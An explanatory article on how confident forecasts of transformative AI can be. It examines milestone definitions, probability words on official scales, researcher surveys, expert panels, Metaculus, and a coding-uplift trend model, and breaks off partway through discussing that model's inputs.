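# How confident can a forecast of transformative AI in the near future be, and what does it assume?

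## What does it mean to call transformative AI "highly likely" soon?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Researchers, company executives and forecasting groups publish estimates of when it will arrive, usually called timelines. Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over the arrival date, but people often reduce it to a single year or adjective. Governments, funders and individuals plan around these estimates, and a plan that needs ten years to produce results may have to change if transformative AI is three years away.

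The sentence "Transformative AI is highly likely soon, barring collapse" contains a milestone (transformative AI), a date (soon), a probability (highly likely) and a condition (barring collapse), all of them vague. Two people can agree with it and still expect transformative AI thirty years apart. If nothing seems to have happened by 2035, its author can say that "soon" meant 2045 or that the milestone has arrived without anyone noticing.

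The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, asks analysts for the same four parts. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, tells them to address "the likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome" and to state any assumption on which the argument depends. AI forecasters sometimes come close to this standard. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define the milestone, name the year and state the condition, but "likely" is less precise than the rest of the forecast.

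### The milestone

The term "transformative AI" comes from the American funder Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The first is conceptual: AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is a checklist, and any one item is enough:

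- AI can do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists who develop some technology, and that technology later gets the credit for such a transition.
- AI can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre becomes the main driver of such a transition.

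Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything on the checklist would quite likely satisfy the first.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this is. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. His charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history show a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that consulting firms were already describing AI as transforming business, and that AI surveillance could already help authoritarian governments suppress dissent.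 Both are weaker senses of "transformative" that fall far short of Karnofsky's bar.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different milestone, AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Definitions vary enough that people disagree about whether it has already arrived. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition. A writer in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability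 alignment* (2026) explains that the leading systems of 2025 fell short of this standard because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and theirs were very uneven, with strong knowledge but a weak ability to store long-term memories.

Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has largely stopped using "AGI" as a precise term. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones, the first three in this table. The rest are the terms most other forecasts use.

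| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task |
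| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI | AI matches capable humans across most cognitive work |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution |

The group sets a numerical test for each of its own milestones. An Automated Coder, using 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much coding done as the company's human coders would without any AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must first qualify as an Automated Coder. Using 1% of the computing power, it must also match a research staff in which everyone is as good as the best person at "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them.

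That last requirement puts the two in a strict order. Every possible future with a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 is also one with an Automated Coder by then. So for any date t:

P(Superhuman AI Researcher by t) ≤ P(Automated Coder by t)

If reaching milestone B entails having reached milestone A, B cannot be more probable than A by any date, and B's median date cannot be earlier than A's. For example, the researcher milestone entails the coder milestone, so someone who gives the coder a 60% chance by 2028 and the researcher 65% has made an arithmetical mistake, whatever the evidence.

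Other pairs of milestones are harder to rank. Top-Expert-Dominating AI must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs, after three months' preparation and with the resources of a large technology company. In principle, AI research could fall in the remaining 5%, or the system could manage research only at a cost well above the 1% budget. It's reasonable to treat Top-Expert-Dominating AI as the harder milestone, as Lifland and colleagues do when they give it only 35–65% before 2028, but the definitions don't quite guarantee it. The same name can also refer to milestones of different difficulty. In 2016 Karnofsky took HLMI to mean AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The definition in the table requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply, so a probability for the older HLMI is at best an upper bound on the probability of the newer one.

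### Capability, deployment and effect

Transformative AI has no fixed place in this order because it is defined by its effect on the world, while the other milestones are defined by what AI systems can do. The *Transformative AI* page on the forum LessWrong makes this distinction. A capable system has to be deployed at scale, on work that matters, before it can have that effect.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that there might not be enough computing power to run Top-Expert-Dominating AI in all those remote jobs at once. Its test requires only that the AI could do any tenth of them using half of the AI-relevant computing power in the United States. If a system barely passed, all of that computing power would cover about a fifth of the jobs, and most office workers would still be working.

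Transformative AI could also come before AGI. Karnofsky wanted a term that would cover AI that outperforms humans in only a few domains, if those domains mattered enough. His example was a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system could still be very bad at many things that people do easily, in which case it would not be AGI.

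Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people mean by a timeline, including the time until a system with particular capabilities exists, the time until some impact in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He expects some of the gaps between these points to be short, since an AI that can take over AI research can help build its successors. That may be right, but it is an empirical claim, and a forecaster who relies on it should give it its own probability.

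The arithmetic is simple. Let A be "Top-Expert-Dominating AI exists by 2032" and T be "transformative AI has arrived by 2032". Then

P(T) = P(T given A) × P(A) + P(T given not A) × P(not A)

P(T given A) is the probability of T in the cases where A is true. Suppose, for illustration, that A, the capability, has a probability of 80%. Suppose also that T, effects on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2032, follows in 60% of those cases and comes about some other way in 5% of the rest. P(T) is then 0.48 + 0.01, or 49%, so the transformation is about as likely as not even though the capability is highly likely.

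### The date

Forecasters have to replace "soon" with a date before they can give it a probability, and a single date tells the reader very little. In this invented example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives some well-defined milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 25% by 2029, 50% by 2032, 75% by 2042 and 90% by 2070. The last two columns below assume that the chance is spread evenly within each period. The first of them gives the chance of arrival in any one year as seen from 2026. The second gives the average hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the milestone arrives, given that it has not arrived yet.

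| Period | Arrived by the end of it | Arrives during it | Chance per year, seen from 2026 | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028–2029 | 25% | 15% | 7.5% | 9% |
| 2030–2032 | 50% | 25% | 8.3% | 13% |
| 2033–2042 | 75% | 25% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 2043–2070 | 90% | 15% | 0.5% | 3% |
| After 2070, or never | | 10% | | |

The median date, by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened, is 2032. The 80% interval runs from 2027, when that chance reaches 10%, to 2070, when it reaches 90%. Although the interval spans 43 years, the forecaster still leaves a one-in-five chance that the milestone falls outside it. The modal date, the single most probable year, is 2027, five years before the median, and it has only a 10% chance of being right. When a forecaster names a year, it helps to know which of these dates it is.

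If "highly likely" means a probability of at least 80%, this forecast makes the milestone highly likely by 2070, when its probability is 90%, but not by 2032 (50%) or 2042 (75%). If the probability is spread evenly between 2042 and 2070, it reaches 80% in about 2051. The forecaster can honestly say that the milestone might arrive next year and has an even chance of arriving within six years, but can call it "highly likely soon" only if 25 years counts as soon.

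Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2032. The remaining probabilities sum to only 50%, so each one doubles to bring the total back to 100%. The chance of arrival by 2042 is now 25/50, or 50%, and the median has moved from 2032 to 2042. The forecaster had given a delay past 2032 a 50% chance, though critics would probably say that the forecast had failed.

### The condition

The phrase "barring collapse" makes the forecast conditional, so it applies only if there is no collapse. An unconditional forecast accounts for the chance of war, collapse, regulation and every other interruption. Both kinds are useful, but a reader who mistakes a conditional probability for an unconditional one will overestimate how likely transformative AI is soon if the condition excludes cases where it would arrive later.

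A condition can also leave a forecast with almost no content. If "collapse" means whatever stops AI from advancing, then the forecast is only that AI will arrive unless something stops it, which is hard to disagree with. To be informative, the condition has to be an event that an observer could recognise without first checking whether AI had arrived. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, written for the UN's climate panel, advise authors whose finding depends on another finding to consider evaluating the certainty of each independently. A forecaster who follows that advice gives separate probabilities for AI arriving if there is no collapse and for a collapse happening.

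### What "highly likely" means on published scales

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the agencies had in mind. Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

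Kent told the story in 1964 and, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, proposed to fix the problem with a short table of odds that gave each band a fixed set of words. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the table gave language a bogus precision. They had a point, since readers may not absorb even a carefully stated definition. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* had also found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest. Kent never got his table printed in the back of every estimate, but official bodies have since adopted scales much like it.

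The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets seven probability bands for American intelligence analysts. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) includes its own likelihood scale in its guidance note. An Econlib blogger (2017) shared his son's suggestion that every serious book should open with a glossary of its probability words, and wrote one for himself.

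| Scale | "Likely" | "Highly likely", or the nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | 63–87% (75%, give or take about 12) | 87–99% (93%, give or take about 6); he lists "highly likely" as a synonym of "almost certain" |
| ICD 203 | 55–80% | 80–95%, for "very likely" or "highly probable" |
| UK yardstick | about 55–75% | about 80–90% |
| Climate panel | 66–100% | 90–100%, for "very likely" |
| Econlib | over 51% | over 80% |

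Only three of the five scales use the exact phrase "highly likely". The American intelligence standard and the climate panel use "very likely" instead, but define it differently. An 85% probability is "very likely" on the American scale but only "likely" on the climate panel's. The climate panel's "likely" range also includes its "very likely" range, whereas the American and British ranges do not overlap. When Lifland and colleagues call an arrival in 2027 "likely", that would mean 55–80% on the American scale and at least 66% on the climate panel's.

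The case for using 80% as the threshold for "highly likely" is that it is the lowest minimum that any of the five scales in the table sets for that phrase or its nearest equivalent. A forecast below 80% therefore falls short on all five. A forecast of exactly 80% would still fall short on Kent's scale, where the minimum is about 87%, and on the climate panel's, where it is 90%. An 80% forecast also leaves a one-in-five chance that the event doesn't happen by the date, which is a lot for a phrase that people often hear as near-certainty.

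Official scales also separate probability from confidence, which is how solid the grounds for the probability are. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low, according to the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex and volatile the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Karnofsky made a similar distinction in 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would agree. He was highly confident only that the investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

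Guidance differs on what forecasters should do when the evidence is poor. Where evidence is limited and experts disagree, Mastrandrea and colleagues' guidance for the climate panel asks authors to describe the evidence and the disagreement, and to give a probability for a single event only when confidence is high. Read strictly, that might rule out calling transformative AI "highly likely" at all, even if the forecaster privately gives it a high probability. ODNI wants analysts to make the difficult judgment anyway and accept the risk of being wrong. ODNI's rule seems more useful for transformative AI, since people have to plan either way and will rely on some probability, stated or not. But it obliges forecasters to say how easily their estimate might change. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, mentions criticism that authors applied the climate panel's scheme inconsistently and that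 the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

### What it takes to get to 80%

Odds make it easier to see how much evidence a high probability requires. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 80% is 4 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

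odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

To move from 50% to 90%, a forecaster needs evidence that is nine times as likely if transformative AI arrives by the date as it would be otherwise. Moving from 50% to 80% takes evidence that is four times as likely, and moving from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 80% takes evidence that is sixteen times as likely.

These probabilities take a lot of evidence to justify. Suppose rapid improvement on some benchmark over the next year has a 90% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming by 2032 and a 60% chance if it isn't. The ratio is only 1.5, so a forecaster at 50% who sees that improvement should move to 60%. Passing 80% would take four independent pieces of evidence of that strength, and passing 90% would take six. Independent evidence is hard to get. Benchmark scores, company revenue and engineers' reports of working faster may all rise because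 of the same new model, in which case they count for less than three separate observations.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of the things they give an 80% chance come true. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a good 80% forecast can still fail. Transformative AI arrives at most once, so any evidence about a forecaster's calibration has to come from their other predictions, preferably many of them, with definitions and dates precise enough for someone else to score.

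The Brier score, a rule for scoring forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a failed 90% forecast scores more than twice as badly as a failed 60% one. Going from 60% to 90% improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it doesn't, so the higher forecast has a better expected score only if the event's real chance is above 75%. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. Someone who believes 65% and says so can expect a score of about 0.23. If they say 90% to sound more decisive, they can expect 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would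 get by answering 50% to everything.

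## What do surveys, expert panels and forecasting groups say?

Group forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, but none of the surveys and panels described here gives even an 80% chance of reaching a milestone close to transformative AI by 2030 or 2040. The highest figures for 2040 are around 70–75%, and they depend on a generous definition of the milestone or on extrapolation. The dates people quote from these forecasts are usually medians, which means the forecast gives only a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by that date.

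### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest round, in which 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues responded in 2023. Of these, 1,714 gave dates for HLMI, the milestone that covers every task. Their combined answers give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

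Another 774 respondents gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", so the dates for both exclude the time it takes to build the machines and put them to work.

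These forecasts changed a lot in a short time. The median date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then fell to 2047 in the next survey, the first after ChatGPT's release. The median date for full automation went from 2136 to 2164, then fell to 2116. AI Impacts published the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

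Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent (such as the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone), fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches high probabilities very slowly because it includes people who think the milestone is centuries away. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) used the same curves to find the dates at which the probability reaches 80%. These are 2110 for HLMI, more than sixty years after its median date, and 2843 for full automation.

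The year 2843 is not a credible prediction, because it comes from averaging two groups with very different views. Adamczewski found that the answers on full automation for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, with few in between. An average of such answers may be a reasonable summary of the whole group, but very few respondents hold a view close to it.

Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, so differences between those who responded and those who didn't could have skewed the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives reasons to think that any such bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress",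 respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. One measured bias runs the other way, because researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others did but were less likely to respond. A fully representative sample might therefore have given slightly earlier dates.

Researchers' forecasts may also depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI agents to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about when. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. A survey of everyone who publishes at AI conferences combines both groups' answers.

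### How the wording moves the answers

Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents for the probability of a milestone within fixed numbers of years, and the other half for the number of years until it reached fixed probabilities. For HLMI, the half given fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away, around 2057, and the half given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, around 2040. Because the assignment was random, the wording is the only plausible explanation for a gap that size. If respondents had settled beliefs about HLMI, the two halves would have given roughly the same forecast.

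The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same pattern without any curve-fitting. These are the median answers to each version:

| Question | HLMI (every task) | Full automation (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
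| Chance within 40 years | 50% | |
| Chance within 50 years | | 10% |

Respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50% or 30%, depending on how the question is worded. The wording also changes how many would call HLMI highly likely soon. Among those who gave years, about 15% expected a 90% chance of HLMI by 2038, while among those who gave probabilities, at most about 15% put the chance above 75% even by 2043.

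The gap between the two milestones is even larger, at about 70 years, and it is in the wrong direction. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore be at least as probable as HLMI by any date, or very nearly so, but the respondents judged it far less probable. The forecasts for AI research have a similar problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, the median answers gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043 and a 30% chance of being able to do every task by then.

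80,000 Hours suggests that respondents might have pictured a world where machines are better at everything but people still work in some jobs, such as being priests. That may be part of the explanation, although both questions included an instruction to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

The two questions also differ on "barring collapse", because only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". That condition rules out wars and catastrophes that would delay AI, so it should make the HLMI dates earlier. But we can't tell from the survey how much earlier, because the questions differed in other ways. The full-automation group had already estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. They also had to name an occupation that would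 be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. And the full-automation question was about occupations, while the HLMI question was about tasks. To isolate the effect of the instruction, AI Impacts would have to give the same question to two random groups and include the instruction for only one.

Still, a rough bound is possible. Suppose the two milestones are really the same event, and the instruction explains the whole gap. For any date t,

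P(milestone by t) ≥ P(milestone by t given no disruption) × P(no disruption)

The averaged answers give 20% by 2051 without the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and at least 50% with it. If the instruction alone explained this gap, respondents would have to put the chance of no such disruption by mid-century at 40% (0.20/0.50) or lower, and the chance of one at 60% or higher. Nobody asked them for that probability, but 60% seems too high for a typical AI researcher, so most of the gap probably comes from the rest of the wording.

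It's hard to say which set of dates to trust more. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own research areas had come towards human-level performance since they started working in them. Extending that rate forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the HLMI answer (24 years) than to the full-automation answer (93 years). But reaching human level in one research area is easier than reaching it in everything.

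Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions and take the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean. That gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and only moderate confidence in combining the questions. He is much more confident that any summary should show how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

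People often report these results without saying how they were obtained. Adamczewski found that the HLMI dates have circulated far more widely than the full-automation ones. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the HLMI question as being about AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human. That definition belongs to an older and much easier milestone of the same name.

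### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting political and economic events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

To count as AGI under the panel's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It doesn't need a robot body, so the definition is easier to meet than that of HLMI in that respect.

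The panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median estimate was 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. The institute's heading for the result includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a reader could easily mistake for an unconditional even chance of AGI by then.

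It doesn't mean that, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees in this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% puts it back:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Counting the chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the date at which the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That date is about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. The milestone is highly likely only by the end of the century. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a conditional median date of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047.

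These products are approximate because the median of a product does not always equal the product of the medians. For example, three panellists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30%, 50% and 70%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' unconditional chances for 2050 are 30%, 40% and 35%, with a median of 35%. Calculating the exact figure for the real panel would require the individual answers.

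The question also measures when the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI is first built. The panellists also disagree widely. In 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

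### The nearest thing to a forecast of transformative AI

The panel's eighth wave also included a question about AI's effect on the world, which is what defines transformative AI. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"), and the rise of humans at level 10.

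On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Karnofsky's definition requires a change that matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. If only levels 9 and 10 meet that requirement, the probability of transformative AI by 2040 is 35% for the experts and about 32% for the superforecasters. If level 8, a change on the scale of electricity, also counts, the probabilities are 70% and about 66%. So neither group considers transformative AI highly likely by 2040, even when level 8 is included.

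Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question both in the summer of 2025 and in this wave, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most respondents changed their answer by less than one level.

The 2023 survey suggests that a forecast of HLMI can't stand in for a forecast of transformative AI. Grace and colleagues asked how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically after HLMI. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Many forecasters disagree and expect AI to speed up research well before it can do every task. But someone who cites the survey's HLMI dates in support of "transformative AI soon" leaves out the respondents' view that a dramatic acceleration was unlikely to follow within two years.

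### Metaculus and other forecasting groups

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, has an AGI question with nearly 2,000 responses. According to 80,000 Hours, as of February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. But the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later in the year to February 2026.

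The Metaculus question resolves when an AI system meets four conditions, which include general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours criticises this definition as both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because robotics lags behind other areas, so AI could be doing remote jobs or helping with scientific research before any system met the robotic condition. It is too lax because it doesn't require a system to work independently on long projects or to have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. An early date on Metaculus is therefore weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive early. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

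The two published points, 25% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2033, imply a hazard rate of about 10% a year. As a rough extrapolation, if that rate continued, the probability would be about 75% by the end of 2040 and would pass 80% in about 2042. Reaching 80% would probably take longer, because hazard rates tend to fall in forecasts with a long tail. The longer AGI fails to arrive, the more weight forecasters give to the possibility that it is hard to build.

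Older forecasts by people with strong records differed widely, even though they used the same definition. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had engaged much more with AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, which may account for some of the difference. The rest probably reflects how much each group knew about AI and how interested in it they were to begin with, though outsiders can't easily tell knowledge from enthusiasm.

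Lifland and colleagues are more confident, but about a narrower milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher that they consider likely in 2027.

### What people at AI companies expect

The leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. 80,000 Hours summarises them as expecting AGI in two to five years and, as of January 2025, put the date by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI at 2026. It also notes that they didn't define AGI clearly. The leaders can see unreleased systems, but they also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, so their incentives alone are a poor reason to ignore them.

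Their employees have been more cautious. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. They were asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately, and a serious risk is enough to justify that request. "Could be close" has no date or probability. It is compatible with either a 20% or a 90% chance of automating AI research by 2030, so it can't support "highly likely", regardless of the number of signatories.

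Some individuals made stronger claims about capability. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the statement, wrote in a comment on it that the leading labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Like the statement, the comment gave no date.

### Which forecasts reach 80%?

The table compares the main forecasts at the same two dates. Where a group gave no figure for a date, the table gives a range based on the nearest dates it did cover. The panel's AGI figures already include the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

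| Forecast | Respondents | Milestone | Condition | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | HLMI | Science continues undisrupted | 10–20% | 20–50% |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Full automation of labour | None stated | Under 10% | 10–20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most panellists agree AGI exists | None stated | Under 20% | Just over 20% |
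| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AI at least as important as agriculture | None stated | | 35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AI at least as important as electricity | None stated | | 70% |
| Metaculus, February 2026, in 80,000 Hours | Nearly 2,000 responses | AGI, including robotics | None stated | About 32% | About 75%, if the hazard rate holds |
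| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | At least "likely" | At least "likely" |

Only the last row might pass 80% by 2030, because a milestone that is already likely by the end of 2027 can only become more likely with three more years. But that milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is a capability inside an AI company, and the forecast assumes that nobody slows development down. Transformative AI requires further steps, each with its own probability.

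The Metaculus and panel figures also predate the evidence from autumn 2026 that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecast forward. Someone who thinks that evidence is strong can reasonably give a higher probability, but how much higher depends on the starting figure. The panel's figure for an impact at least as great as agriculture's by 2040 is 35%, and raising it to 80% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. Raising the 70% for an impact at least as great as electricity's to 80% takes a ratio of about 1.7. The choice between these two definitions of "transformative" therefore makes a larger difference than most single pieces of evidence could.

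## How do trend models turn present progress into an arrival date?

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project get their early dates largely by extrapolating trends. A trend forecast takes four steps, each with an assumption behind it:

1. Choose a measure of progress, such as the length of task that AI can complete. This assumes that the measure tracks the abilities the milestone requires.
2. Estimate how fast the measure is growing. This assumes that the measurements are comparable over time and that the chosen period is typical.
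3. Choose the level of the measure that corresponds to the milestone. This assumes that there is such a level.
4. Extend the trend until it reaches that level. This assumes that whatever has driven the growth will continue.

Good data can improve the estimate of the growth rate, but the level in step 3 is always a judgment, because nobody has yet built a system that meets the milestone.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

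Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers' work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used it for what they consider the best simple forecast of an Automated Coder, the project's milestone for the full automation of coding. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides. It assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate. If D is the doubling time, then

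months to the milestone = D × log2((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

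The evidence for these inputs is thin. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4x in an April 2026 survey. Kokotajlo's 2x lies between the two.

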